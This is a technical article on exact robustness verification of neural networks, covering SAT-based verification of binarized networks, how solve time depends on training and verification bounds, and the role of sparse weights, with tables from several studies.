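**At ε = 0.2,** only x₃ is fixed, and neither neuron's output follows from the pixels alone, so the solver must work backwards from the wrong label. If A is 0, at most one of the three pixels can be 1. x₃ is already 1, so x₁ and x₂ must be 0. That makes "not x₁" and "not x₂" both true, so B is 1, which contradicts the requirement that B be 0. The proof takes more steps but still needs no branching.

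**At ε = 0.3,** all three pixels are free. Requiring A = 0 and B = 0 no longer fixes any of them, so the solver has to guess. It might proceed as follows:

1. It branches by setting x₁ = 1.
2. Since A is 0 and one of its literals is now true, x₂ and x₃ must be 0.
3. "Not x₂" and "not x₃" are then true, so B must be 1. This conflicts with B = 0.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to its guess and adds the clause "x₁ is 0".
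5. With x₁ = 0, one literal in B's rule is true. Since B is 0, x₂ and x₃ must both be 1.
6. This makes A equal to 1, which conflicts with A = 0. No guesses remain to undo, so no counterexample exists.

The solver needed one guess to rule out all eight possible inputs. In a real network, a conflict usually depends on several guesses. The new clause forbids that combination, so the solver never has to examine it again, even in a distant part of the search. Short clauses save the most work because they rule out more assignments. A clause with one literal rules out half of all assignments, while one with ten literals rules out only one in 1,024.

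More free pixels therefore make the search longer in two ways. Fewer neurons are decided before the search begins, so the solver has to guess more. Each guess also tends to determine fewer other values, because more literals in every rule are still unknown, so a conflict may appear only after many guesses and produce a longer clause. Jia and Rinard also observed slower verification at larger bounds, which they attribute to the larger input space.

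As with ReLU networks, the shortest proof stays the same length or grows as ε rises. An individual run may still be shorter at a larger ε, because MiniSatCS randomly chooses whether to try true or false first when it branches.

### Training neurons to be predictable

The value of k affects how soon the solver can determine a neuron's output. If four of a neuron's 20 literals are known to be true and four are known to be false, the output is already 1 when k is 3. When k is 10, the output is still undecided, because the final count of true literals could be anything from 4 to 16.

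A low k also makes a neuron's output easier to predict before the solver knows any inputs. If each of the 20 literals were independently true or false with equal probability, a neuron with k = 3 would output 1 in 99.98% of cases, and one with k = 10 would do so in 59%. The output is hardest to predict when k is near n/2. Real inputs don't follow this distribution, so the percentages are only illustrative. The same reasoning applies to "at most k" rules, whose output becomes 0 once more than k literals are true.

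Jia and Rinard use this property in a training method called cardinality bound decay. "Cardinality bound" is their name for k. They add a penalty to the training loss for every neuron whose k is above 5, in proportion to the excess. Training then has to balance the penalty against the ordinary loss. They tested several penalty strengths on a large MNIST network with a training bound and a verification bound of 0.3, using 40 random test images and a one-hour limit per image:

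| Penalty strength | Mean k | Mean solve time | Longest solve time | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148.3 | 2,442.7 s | 3,600 s (limit) | 98.88% | 89.23% |
| 0.00001 | 4.3 | 32.8 s | 1,288 s | 97.37% | 87.60% |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 0.040 s | 96.97% | 87.82% |
| 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 0.012 s | 96.26% | 87.82% |

The strongest penalty made the solver about 490,000 times faster on average but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 2.62 percentage points. The real speed-up was larger, because without the penalty the solver ran out of time on 65% of the images.

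Lower k seems to be the main cause. The penalised networks also have more zero weights than the unpenalised one, which could make them easier to verify, but this can't explain the differences among the penalised networks. The network with the weakest penalty had slightly more zero weights than the one with the strongest (89% against 87%) but took thousands of times longer to verify. Jia and Rinard trained each network only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

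The penalty also sped up solving without adversarial training. On a large MNIST network trained without perturbations, it cut the mean solve time from 2,595 seconds to 0.66 seconds, but accuracy fell from 98.94% to 96.88%.

A few neurons with a high k may be enough to keep verification slow. Jia and Rinard compared two MNIST networks trained with the penalty but with different methods of removing weights. The networks had similar mean values of k (4.3 and 3.8), but their highest values were 146.3 and 22.3. The solver averaged 886 seconds on the network with the higher maximum and 0.66 seconds on the other. The zero weights were also distributed differently between the layers, so the maximum k may not explain the whole difference in solving time.

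On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the accuracy loss was much larger. The strongest penalty reduced the mean solve time from 206 to 0.009 seconds, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 53.91% to 35.17%. Accuracy under attack rose from 15.32% to 24.69%, which suggests that the penalty also made the network less sensitive to perturbations. Accuracy on unperturbed images may have fallen because a neuron with nearly the same output for every image gives the next layer little information about the image.

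Networks can be hard to verify even when they are built from neurons with a low k. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for binarized networks too. The proof turns each clause of three literals into a neuron with k = 1, which outputs 1 if at least one of the literals is true.

### How EEV compares with other verifiers

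In 2020, Jia and Rinard reported that EEV was between 338 and 2,441 times faster, including build time, than the verifier of Xiao and colleagues on ReLU networks with the same layout. They took the ReLU times from Xiao and colleagues' 2018 paper, so hardware differences affect these ratios. ReLU verifiers have also become much faster since.

The binarized networks were sometimes much less robust than the ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, EEV proved robustness for 26% of test images on the small binarized network and 30% on the large one. The ReLU verifier proved robustness for 46% and 41% on the corresponding ReLU networks, even though it timed out on some images.

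Exact verification has also been extended to quantized networks, which use small whole numbers instead of single bits. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) first applies an interval analysis adapted to rounding, then uses an integer linear programming solver if that is inconclusive. This method handles networks more than twice as large as earlier methods could.

The closest recent successor to EEV's solver, MiniSatCS, is CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It also works with counting rules directly, but it learns shorter clauses. Suppose a rule needs two true literals for an output of 1, and the solver finds five true literals although it has already set the output to 0. MiniSatCS includes all five in its explanation of the conflict, while CryptoMiniSat-BNN includes only two, since any two are enough to cause it.

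Yang and colleagues ran both solvers on 960 problems from a collection that Baluta and colleagues created. Both solved every problem, and CryptoMiniSat-BNN was about twice as fast overall. Its slowest run took 75 seconds, compared with 309 for MiniSatCS. Unlike MiniSatCS, CryptoMiniSat-BNN can also write out a proof for a separate program to check. That program confirmed 124 of the proofs for the 125 problems with no counterexample within the time limit. While developing this system, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their own solver that caused incorrect propagation.

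The factor of two may not hold for the problems EEV was designed for, which limit how far each pixel may move, whereas the 960 problems limit how many input bits may change. All but 125 of the 960 also have a counterexample, so the comparison mostly measures how quickly the solvers find counterexamples rather than how quickly they prove robustness.

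## Does the cost keep rising, or does it peak?

For a single image, verification time usually peaks near the robustness radius, the smallest ε at which a counterexample exists. Below the radius, the verifier has to prove that every input in the perturbation set is classified correctly, which gets harder as the set grows. Above it, the verifier only has to find one misclassified input, which is often much faster than proving that none exists.

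### What carries over from one bound to another

A set of cases that proves robustness at one ε also proves it at every smaller ε, so the shortest proof for an image can't get shorter as ε rises towards the radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves the general rule that a case with no counterexample in one set of inputs has none in any subset of it.

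This changes abruptly at the radius. A proof of robustness just below it may need thousands of cases, but just above it a single misclassified input is enough to disprove robustness.

This argument concerns the shortest possible answer, and a solver may take much longer to find an answer. Running time depends partly on the solver's methods. Tjeng and colleagues gave the same MNIST problems to three optimisers. The commercial optimiser Gurobi averaged 3.52 seconds per image, while the open-source Cbc and GLPK averaged 18.92 and 35.78 seconds. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of images.

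Past the radius, increasing ε can add counterexamples but not remove them. It also enlarges the set the solver must search and usually makes more neurons unstable, so the time to find a counterexample doesn't have to fall steadily and may even rise again. Time limits also hide the height of the peak.

### The peak in the two-neuron network

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes most exact verifiers as forms of branch and bound. The solver discards a case once its relaxed margin is above zero. It can also run the network on particular inputs, and it stops the whole search if one has a negative margin.

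The earlier two-neuron network shows both ways of finishing. Its relaxation proves robustness up to an ε of about 0.293, and its robustness radius is 0.315. Suppose the solver always runs the network on the input where the relaxed margin is lowest, which here is the corner (0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε):

| ε | Lowest relaxed margin | Network's margin at that input | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.07 | The relaxation proves robustness |
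| 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.03 | The solver branches on z₂ and checks two cases |
| 0.32 | −0.08 | −0.01 | The input is a counterexample, so the search ends |

Only the middle row requires branching, because the relaxation error there (0.05) is larger than the true margin (0.03).

The same thing happens within each case of a larger network. To discard a case, the solver must reduce the relaxation error until the lower limit rises above zero. As ε approaches the radius, the true margin in the case containing the worst input approaches zero, so the solver must remove nearly all the error there, which can take many splits when hundreds of neurons are unstable.

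How much the cost falls past the radius depends on how the verifier looks for counterexamples. Planet, an early verifier that Bunel and colleagues analyse, reports a counterexample only after it has fixed every neuron as active or inactive, so its cost falls less past the radius. Reluplex repeatedly repairs a trial set of neuron values and finishes as soon as those values are consistent with the network.

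### Evidence from small margins and time-outs

Bunel and colleagues use a property's lowest margin over the input set to measure how comfortably the property holds. The longer version of their paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), tests how this margin affects running time. The base network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, and its property holds with a margin of 1,000 in the units of the network's output. Properties with small margins were significantly harder to verify. Because the experiment varied the margin rather than ε, it supports only part of the explanation for the peak.

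Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They estimated the robustness radius of individual images by running exact verifiers at different values of ε, with a limit of one hour per query. For some images, the verifier proved robustness at one ε and found a counterexample at a larger one, but ran out of time or memory at a value in between. The query at the larger ε was easier than the one in between, so verification does not always get harder as ε increases.

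The table gives the results for four networks with ordinary training, two for MNIST and two for German traffic signs. The gap is the difference between the largest ε at which the verifier proved robustness and the smallest ε at which it found a counterexample.

| Network | Test images with a failed query inside the gap | Mean gap over all solved images | Spacing of tested ε values |
|---|---|---|---|
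| MNIST, 512 neurons | 4.9% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, about 3,000 neurons | 19.4% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Traffic signs, about 1,000 neurons | 25.0% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Traffic signs, about 6,000 neurons | 62.9% | 0.010 | 0.004 |

On the MNIST networks, the verifier usually settled queries on both sides of a very narrow gap. Bosman and colleagues attribute the failures to queries being harder close to the radius. But the percentages include only failures inside the gap, so they alone can't establish that failures are concentrated near the radius. Binary search also makes many queries close to the radius. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, every query failed for 30% of test images, so those images provide no evidence of a peak.

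### Why attacks miss counterexamples near the bound

A verifier can avoid an exact search if an attack such as PGD finds a counterexample first. This works less well just above the radius, where counterexamples are rarer. In the two-neuron network, they make up about 1/8,000 of the perturbation set at ε = 0.32, compared with about 1/50 at ε = 0.4.

PGD finds a counterexample only if it starts somewhere from which its steps lead to one. At ε = 0.32, both neurons are inactive in about 14% of the perturbation set. The margin is constant there, so its gradient is zero and PGD never moves if it starts there. Tjeng and colleagues expected fewer starting points to succeed when the nearest counterexample is far from the original image, because counterexamples then tend to fill less of the perturbation set.

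They tested this on four MNIST networks of the same design, given certified training at bounds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They attacked each network at its own training bound, ε, and grouped the images by robustness radius, which they measured with their exact verifier. PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded when the radius was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the radius approached ε.

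The exact verifier settled every test image on these networks, so its error rates show how many counterexamples PGD missed in the main evaluation:

| Training and verification bound | Errors PGD found | Errors the exact verifier found | Missed by PGD (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 |

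Both bounds rise together in this table, so we can't separate their effects. The comparison by radius has the same problem, because ε was both the training bound and the attack size. Certified training may make counterexamples near the training bound unusually hard to reach, beyond the difficulty of hitting a small target. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many counterexamples just inside the bound, so it would appear robust to PGD.

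When PGD misses a counterexample, the verifier has to find it by exact search, so verification can stay slow somewhat past the radius.

### What this does to averages over a test set

Each image has its own radius, so verification time peaks at different values of ε for different images. The mean time at a chosen ε therefore depends heavily on how many images have radii close to that value.

Bosman and colleagues call the spread of radii across images a robustness distribution. They measured it for 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images. The mean radius ranged from 0.027 to 0.068. For 11 of the networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve.

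On one of these networks, the radii of the training images had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with those values would give:

| Verification bound ε | Images with a radius within 10% of ε | Images still robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.064 | 16% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 1% |

If only images whose radius is close to ε were slow, there would be about 16 times as many slow images at ε = 0.064 as at 0.02 or 0.2. But the difference in mean time also depends on how quickly the verifier handles the other images. Proofs get harder as ε grows even when ε is well below an image's radius, and an attack may not find a counterexample even when ε is well above it.

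A few images can dominate the mean. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues explored at most three nodes for 95% of test images at ε = 0.1, but 103,481 for the hardest one. The hardest 5% accounted for at least 96% of all nodes explored, so a mean over 40 or 100 images can change greatly when the sample includes one more hard image. The node counts don't show whether these hard images had radii near 0.1.

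Using the same images for two networks doesn't remove this problem, because an image whose radius is close to ε on one network may have a much larger or smaller radius on another. Across pairs of the 12 networks, the rank correlation between the radii of the same test images averaged only 0.39. Which network is more robust can also depend on ε. One network was robust on 100% of the training images at ε = 0.012 and another on 93%, but at ε = 0.04 the figures were 49% for the first and 66% for the second.

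Adversarial training also changes the distribution of radii. PGD training with a bound of 0.3 raised one MNIST network's mean radius on test images from 0.031 to 0.268. A verification bound of 0.1 would exceed the radius of most images on the original network but not on the retrained one. Comparing the networks' mean verification times at that bound would therefore mostly compare the time to find counterexamples with the time to prove robustness. A bound near 0.27 would be close to the radius of many more images on the retrained network. A difference in mean time at a single ε may thus reflect the networks' radii as well as how efficiently the solver can analyse each network.

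### Reusing work from a larger bound

Finding a radius by binary search requires a series of queries on the same network and image, and a query near the radius can delay the search for a long time. Bosman and colleagues reduced this delay by running several queries at once and cancelling any that another result made unnecessary. For the MNIST networks with ordinary training, running two at once reduced the mean elapsed time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds. Total processor time rose from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds, because some of the work was wasted.

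Elsaleh and colleagues also reuse partial results from earlier queries. When their verifier rules out a combination of active and inactive neurons, it stores that combination as a conflict. A conflict found at one ε remains valid at every smaller ε, so later queries at a smaller ε can skip it.

In the two-neuron network, suppose the solver tries ε = 0.32 first and branches on z₂. If it begins with the case where the second neuron is active, it finds that the margin there is at least 0.49 and stores "second neuron active" as a conflict. It then finds a counterexample in the other case. When it next tries ε = 0.30, the stored conflict rules out the active case, leaving only the inactive one to check. The relaxation then gives a margin of at least 0.03, which completes the proof without branching.

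A verifier can't reuse conflicts from a smaller ε at a larger one. For example, a counterexample with the first neuron active exists at ε = 0.32 but not at 0.30. Binary search both raises and lowers ε, so for each query the verifier reuses conflicts only from earlier queries at larger values of ε.

Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou, an exact verifier for ReLU networks. A SAT solver compares the stored conflicts with the cases Marabou is considering. It can show that a case is impossible, or work out that another neuron must be active or inactive. They tested the method on 1,000 MNIST images with a small fully connected network, aiming to find each radius to within 0.001:

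| Method | Mean time per image | Radii found within the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 315.6 s | 160 |
| With reuse | 233.5 s | 185 |

Reuse made the search 1.35 times faster, but more than 800 of the 1,000 images remained unsolved. The 1.9-times speed-up in the paper's abstract comes from a different task, in which the verifier repeatedly divides a difficult input region into smaller ones.

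The order of the queries helps explain the modest gain. Once the verifier proves robustness at one ε, binary search never tests a smaller one, so the conflicts from that proof go unused. The verifier can reuse conflicts only from queries that found a counterexample or ended without an answer, and a query that finds a counterexample quickly may record very few. On average, the verifier recorded 107.4 conflicts per image, but inherited conflicts ruled out a case or fixed a neuron only 8.2 times.

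## What was measured when both the training bound and the verification bound were varied?

In 2020, Jia and Rinard varied the training and verification bounds independently, using EEV, their SAT-based verifier for binarized networks. On MNIST, the network trained with the larger bound was up to 119 times faster to verify at the same verification bound. On CIFAR-10, the speedup was always less than a factor of two.

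### Eight networks and three verification bounds

Jia and Rinard used a small network design with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a large one with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They trained each design on MNIST with a training bound of 0.1 or 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 with a training bound of 2/255 or 8/255. EEV checked each of the eight networks at three verification bounds, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

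Jia and Rinard trained all eight networks adversarially with PGD, which needs a gradient. A binarized neuron's output jumps between 0 and 1, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore substituted the gradient of a smooth curve and tuned its steepness so that PGD succeeded as often as possible. Two networks with the same training bound can differ widely in robustness depending on the substitute gradient. On the large CIFAR-10 network with a training bound of 8/255, the tuned gradient gave a verifiable accuracy of 20.08%, compared with 11.13% for the usual substitute.

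Training for the large networks also penalized high counting thresholds. In the last ten epochs, it used counterexamples that EEV found for images where PGD had found none.

Every network for a given dataset rounds pixels with the same step, so at a given verification bound an image has the same free pixels on all of them. Any difference in solve time between networks for the same image and bound must therefore come from the networks themselves or from chance in the solver.

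### Solve times and verifiable accuracies

The MNIST results were:

| Network | Training bound | Solve time at ε = 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 | Verifiable accuracy at ε = 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.0004 s | 0.0021 s | 0.0713 s | 89.29% | 66.49% | 25.45% |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.0004 s | 0.0004 s | 0.0006 s | 90.24% | 82.14% | 66.42% |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.0025 s | 0.0129 s | 0.1269 s | 91.68% | 75.35% | 40.14% |
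| Large | 0.3 | 0.0010 s | 0.0018 s | 0.0039 s | 93.71% | 88.55% | 77.59% |

The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Network | Training bound | Solve time at ε = 2/255 | at 5/255 | at 8/255 | Verifiable accuracy at ε = 2/255 | at 5/255 | at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2/255 | 0.0013 s | 0.0017 s | 0.0025 s | 26.13% | 8.26% | 2.39% |
| Small | 8/255 | 0.0009 s | 0.0011 s | 0.0014 s | 32.18% | 24.82% | 18.93% |
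| Large | 2/255 | 0.0097 s | 0.0136 s | 0.0141 s | 30.49% | 13.30% | 4.98% |
| Large | 8/255 | 0.0087 s | 0.0084 s | 0.0090 s | 31.20% | 26.39% | 22.55% |

Each row shows the effect of the verification bound on one network. As the verification bound rose from 0.1 to 0.3, solve time increased by a factor of about 178 for the small MNIST network with a training bound of 0.1, but only 1.5 for the one with a training bound of 0.3. For the large MNIST networks, the factors were 51 and 3.9, respectively. Only the large CIFAR-10 network with a training bound of 8/255 became slightly faster to solve at a larger verification bound, and its solve time was lowest at the middle bound.

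The effect of training appears when two networks of the same design are compared at the same verification bound. There are 12 such comparisons. The network with the larger training bound was faster in 11, and the remaining one was a tie. Dividing the solve time at the smaller training bound by the solve time at the larger one gives the speed-up:

| Networks | Lowest verification bound | Middle | Highest | Highest, with build time included |
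|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 1.0 | 5.3 | 119 | 6.0 |
| MNIST, large | 2.5 | 7.2 | 33 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

On MNIST, the larger training bound reduced solver time most at the largest verification bound. At a verification bound of 0.3, the solver took about 713 seconds in total for the 10,000 test images on the small network trained with a bound of 0.1, and about 6 seconds on the one trained with a bound of 0.3. At a verification bound of 0.1, it took about 4 seconds on each.

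The effect on CIFAR-10 may have been weak because there was little solve time to save. If pixel values are spread evenly between the points where the rounded value changes, the perturbation can change the rounded value of about 25% of pixels at ε = 2/255 and 98% at 8/255. This roughly fourfold increase in the share of pixels that can change less than doubled the solve time for each of the four networks. The networks also misclassified between 53% and 65% of the unperturbed test images, and for those the original image is already a counterexample.

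The larger training bound lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. On the small networks, accuracy fell from 97.44% to 94.31% for MNIST and from 46.58% to 37.75% for CIFAR-10. But verifiable accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, even at the lowest verification bounds, so the networks that were faster to verify were also more robust.

### The explanations Jia and Rinard offer

Jia and Rinard give two reasons why a larger training bound makes verification faster. The first, which they call "plausible", is that a robust network is less sensitive to changes in its input, so the solver can learn simpler clauses about how the neurons relate. The second is that stronger adversarial training usually, though not always, produces sparser weights.

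They report each network's weight sparsity, but they didn't measure the size of the learned clauses or the networks' sensitivity to the input. Their experiment therefore doesn't test the first explanation, which remains a hypothesis about the solver.

A third possibility is that the training bound changes the neurons' counting thresholds. Lower thresholds made the solver much faster in the penalty experiment, but Jia and Rinard don't report thresholds for the networks with a training bound of 0.1. The small networks were trained without a penalty to keep their thresholds low.

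### How much the times can support

Each result again comes from a single training run, so it's unknown how much solve time would vary between networks trained in the same way. Each dataset also has only two training bounds, which is too few to show whether the gain grows steadily with the training bound or levels off.

Most solve times are a few milliseconds or less, and the tables give them to the nearest tenth of a millisecond. The 0.0006 seconds in the MNIST table could be anything from 0.00055 to 0.00065, so the factor of 119 could be between 110 and 130. Rounding matters more for the tie at ε = 0.1, where either network could be over 20% faster. On CIFAR-10, the largest difference between two networks at the same bound is about 5 milliseconds. Mean build times for a single MNIST network varied by about 3 milliseconds between verification bounds, without consistently rising or falling,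 so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

A few slow images may also account for much of the difference on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, the solver timed out on one of the 10,000 test images for each of the networks with a training bound of 0.1. If that image is counted as 120 seconds, it adds 0.012 seconds to the small network's mean of 0.0713 seconds. Leaving it out would reduce the speed-up from 119 to about 99 times. Jia and Rinard don't report medians for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether a typical image was also much slower.

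Build time exceeded solve time in 22 of the 24 combinations of network and verification bound, all except the two MNIST networks with a training bound of 0.1, checked at 0.3. This is why the factor of 119 shrinks to 6 once build time is included. At ε = 0.1, the large MNIST network with a training bound of 0.3 took slightly longer overall, 0.1162 seconds compared with 0.1115. The practical speedup is therefore smaller than the difference in solve times, though solve time is the better measure of how hard the search is.

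The solver also found a different mix of proofs and counterexamples on the two small MNIST networks. At a verification bound of ε = 0.3, it proved robustness for 25.45% of images on the network trained with a bound of 0.1, and for 66.42% on the one trained with a bound of 0.3. It found counterexamples for almost all the other images.

This difference can't explain the whole speed-up. If proofs took the same time on both networks, and so did finding counterexamples, the mix of the two would matter most when proofs took no time. Solve times would then be proportional to the shares of images without a proof, 74.55% and 33.58%, which differ by a factor of only 2.2. The rest of the factor of 119 must come from individual images taking longer on one network than on the other.

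Some of those images may be slow to verify because their robustness radii are close to 0.3. Based on the verifiable accuracies, 41% of images have a radius between 0.2 and 0.3 on the network with a training bound of 0.1, compared with 16% on the other network. That is again a modest difference, but it is only a rough guide because the accuracies don't show how many of these radii are very close to 0.3.

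At ε = 0.3, PGD failed to find existing counterexamples for 45% of all test images on the network trained at the smaller bound and 14% on the network trained at the larger one. This suggests that the first network's counterexamples were harder to find as well as more numerous, although PGD may fail on binarized networks for reasons that don't affect a SAT solver.

### Real-valued networks in which both bounds rise together

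In EEV, checking each network only at its own training bound would have obscured the large effects of both bounds. Solve time was only 1.5 times as long for the small MNIST network trained and checked at 0.3 as for the one trained and checked at 0.1. The larger verification bound alone would have multiplied solve time by 178, but the larger training bound divided it by 119.

Tjeng and colleagues tested four ReLU networks of the same design on MNIST, each with certified training and each checked at its own training bound:

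| Training and verification bound | Mean total time | Mean nodes explored | 99th percentile of nodes | Mean unstable ReLUs | Mean wrong labels ruled out before the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 1 | 121 | 6.57 |
| 0.2 | 7.32 s | 15.71 | 540 | 116 | 5.84 |
| 0.3 | 5.13 s | 31.58 | 788 | 151 | 4.57 |
| 0.4 | 5.07 s | 57.32 | 932 | 173 | 2.67 |

The search grew 30-fold while total time stayed between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds. At a bound of 0.1, nearly all of that time was build time, so total time is a poor measure of the search. Even at 0.4, the solver needed at most one node for half the images, and a minority of hard images accounted for most of the increase.

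The network at 0.1 also used weights from an earlier paper, whereas Tjeng and colleagues trained the other three themselves with later code. Among those three, total time fell as the bounds rose, although the number of nodes more than tripled. A larger design showed a clearer increase, with mean time rising from 46 seconds at 0.1 to 99 seconds at 0.3 and the mean number of nodes rising from 8 to 306.

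Xiao and colleagues ran a similar series with adversarial training. For their control networks, they also used training and pruning steps that remove small weights and any ReLUs that are rarely needed. For a second set of networks, they added a stability penalty, which discourages unstable ReLUs during training.

| Training and verification bound | Networks | Mean solve time | Mean build time | Mean unstable ReLUs | Images timed out |
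|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Control | 6.43 s | 9.61 s | 278 | 2.87% |
| 0.2 | Control | 9.41 s | 7.15 s | 198 | 4.26% |
| 0.3 | Control | 11.80 s | 5.14 s | 161 | 5.84% |
| 0.1 | With stability penalty | 0.49 s | 4.98 s | 101 | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | With stability penalty | 1.13 s | 4.43 s | 108 | 0.19% |
| 0.3 | With stability penalty | 2.78 s | 4.34 s | 102 | 1.02% |

Solve time rose with the bounds in both sets. Images that reached the 120-second limit account for more than half of the control networks' mean solve times. Without them, the mean would still rise from about 3.1 to 5.1 seconds. Build time fell as the bounds rose, so the total for the control networks rose only from 16.0 to 16.9 seconds.

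Although both bounds differed between the control networks, their unstable ReLUs can still be compared at a verification bound of 0.1. The network trained at 0.1 had 278 unstable ReLUs at that bound. The network trained at 0.3 had 161 at a verification bound of 0.3, and it should have no more than that at 0.1, because lowering the verification bound doesn't widen any neuron's range. The larger training bound therefore went with at least 42% fewer unstable ReLUs at the same verification bound.

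That doesn't show that the network trained at 0.3 would be faster to verify at 0.1, because Xiao and colleagues didn't test this. In their series, solve time nearly doubled even as the number of unstable ReLUs fell.

On CIFAR-10, raising the training and verification bounds together from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the control network's mean solve time from 21.75 to 82.91 seconds, but reduced that of the large network with the stability penalty from 29.88 to 20.14 seconds. The penalty's weight was twice as large at 8/255, which is another reason this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds.

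### Later studies

A limited search found no later study that varies both bounds independently and reports how long an exact verifier takes. Recent work more often varies only one bound. For example, *FocusBranch* varies the verification bound.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduces GPUPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, and tests it on networks trained in different ways. GPUPoly ran orders of magnitude faster on networks with certified training than on those with ordinary or PGD training, even though the certified networks were verified at larger bounds, so training evidently had a strong effect. GPUPoly computes a neuron's limits by tracing them back through earlier layers, and on the certified networks it could often stop early. But the training method and the perturbations both differed between the networks, and the certified networks were substantially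 less accurate.

*VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2023) includes two PGD-trained MNIST networks of the same design, each with six hidden layers of 500 neurons. The experiment mainly compares networks with sparser versions of themselves, so it provides more evidence about sparsity than about the training bound.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* that adversarial training usually makes networks more robust but doesn't make them easier to verify, which conflicts with EEV's results on MNIST. Their method searches for a nearby input that changes the pattern of neuron activity as much as possible, then trains the network to reduce that change. They tested it at several verification bounds and report that it sped up verification by up to 450%.

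Liu and colleagues also point out that the stability penalty Xiao and colleagues used depends on neuron limits computed at one perturbation bound, and that those limits shift when the bound changes. A network that is fast to verify at its training bound may therefore lose much of that advantage at a different bound.

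## How much of the speed-up comes from sparser weights?

Jia and Rinard attribute the speed-up to lower sensitivity to the input and to sparser weights, which they say stronger adversarial training usually produces. The sparsity explanation requires that the training produce more zero weights and that those zeros make the solver faster. Good evidence shows that zeros help solvers. But adversarial training doesn't always produce more of them, and the EEV networks that gained the most zeros weren't the ones whose verification sped up most.

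### Why adversarial training favours zero weights

In a linear classifier with two labels, the score is w·x + b, and its sign determines the label. If y is 1 for one true label and −1 for the other, the margin is y(w·x + b). As with a first-layer neuron's input, a perturbation can shift the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

loss( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ )

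Xiao and colleagues conclude from this argument that adversarial training of a linear network is equivalent to ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a fixed multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. They note that Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that attacks on linear networks get stronger as this norm grows. ℓ1 regularisation tends to produce exact zeros because it pushes every weight towards zero equally hard, however small the weight is, whereas a penalty on squared weights pushes less as a weight shrinks.

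Setting the derivative of the adversarial logistic loss to zero shows that a pixel gets a weight of exactly zero if its average brightness differs by less than 2ε between the two classes, where images with smaller worst-case margins count more toward the average. An attacker could erase such a difference by brightening the pixel by ε in one class and darkening it by ε in the other. Training with a bound of 0.1 therefore zeroes the weights of pixels whose averages differ by less than 0.2, and a bound of 0.3 raises that threshold to 0.6. The averages also change with the training bound, so the number of zero weights doesn't have to rise steadily.

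Adversarial training differs from ℓ1 regularisation even for a linear classifier, because the ℓ1 norm of the weights appears inside the loss, where its effect fades for images with large margins. If every training image has a positive margin even under the worst perturbation, doubling w and b doubles all these margins and lowers the loss. The norm can then grow without limit, whereas ℓ1 regularisation would stop it. Adversarial training instead limits the norm relative to the margins. This can still favour zero weights, because rescaling the weights doesn't change which of them are zero.

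The resemblance to ℓ1 regularisation is weaker with more than two labels. The margin between labels j and k falls by at most ε‖wⱼ − wₖ‖₁, so perturbing a pixel that has the same weight for both labels doesn't change the margin, even if that weight is large.

Hidden layers weaken it further, because the effects of different neurons can cancel. In the toy network from the first section, x₁ has no effect on the margin when both ReLUs are active, even though no weight is zero.

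In a binarized network, each nonzero weight is 1 or −1, so a neuron's ‖w‖₁ is its number of nonzero weights, and training can lower it only by setting weights to zero. Training can still make the neuron more robust without new zeros by moving its counting threshold further from the counts that typical images produce.

### Whether the networks became sparser

Xiao and colleagues report that networks with adversarial or certified training often have many sparse layers, but they don't give percentages. Jia and Rinard give percentages for networks trained with their method BinMask, which trains two numbers for each weight, one for its sign and one for whether it is kept. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks values towards zero, acts on the second number and removes weights that contribute little, so some weights are zero even without adversarial training.

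| Network | Zero weights with no perturbations in training | With the smaller training bound | With the larger training bound |
|---|---|---|---|
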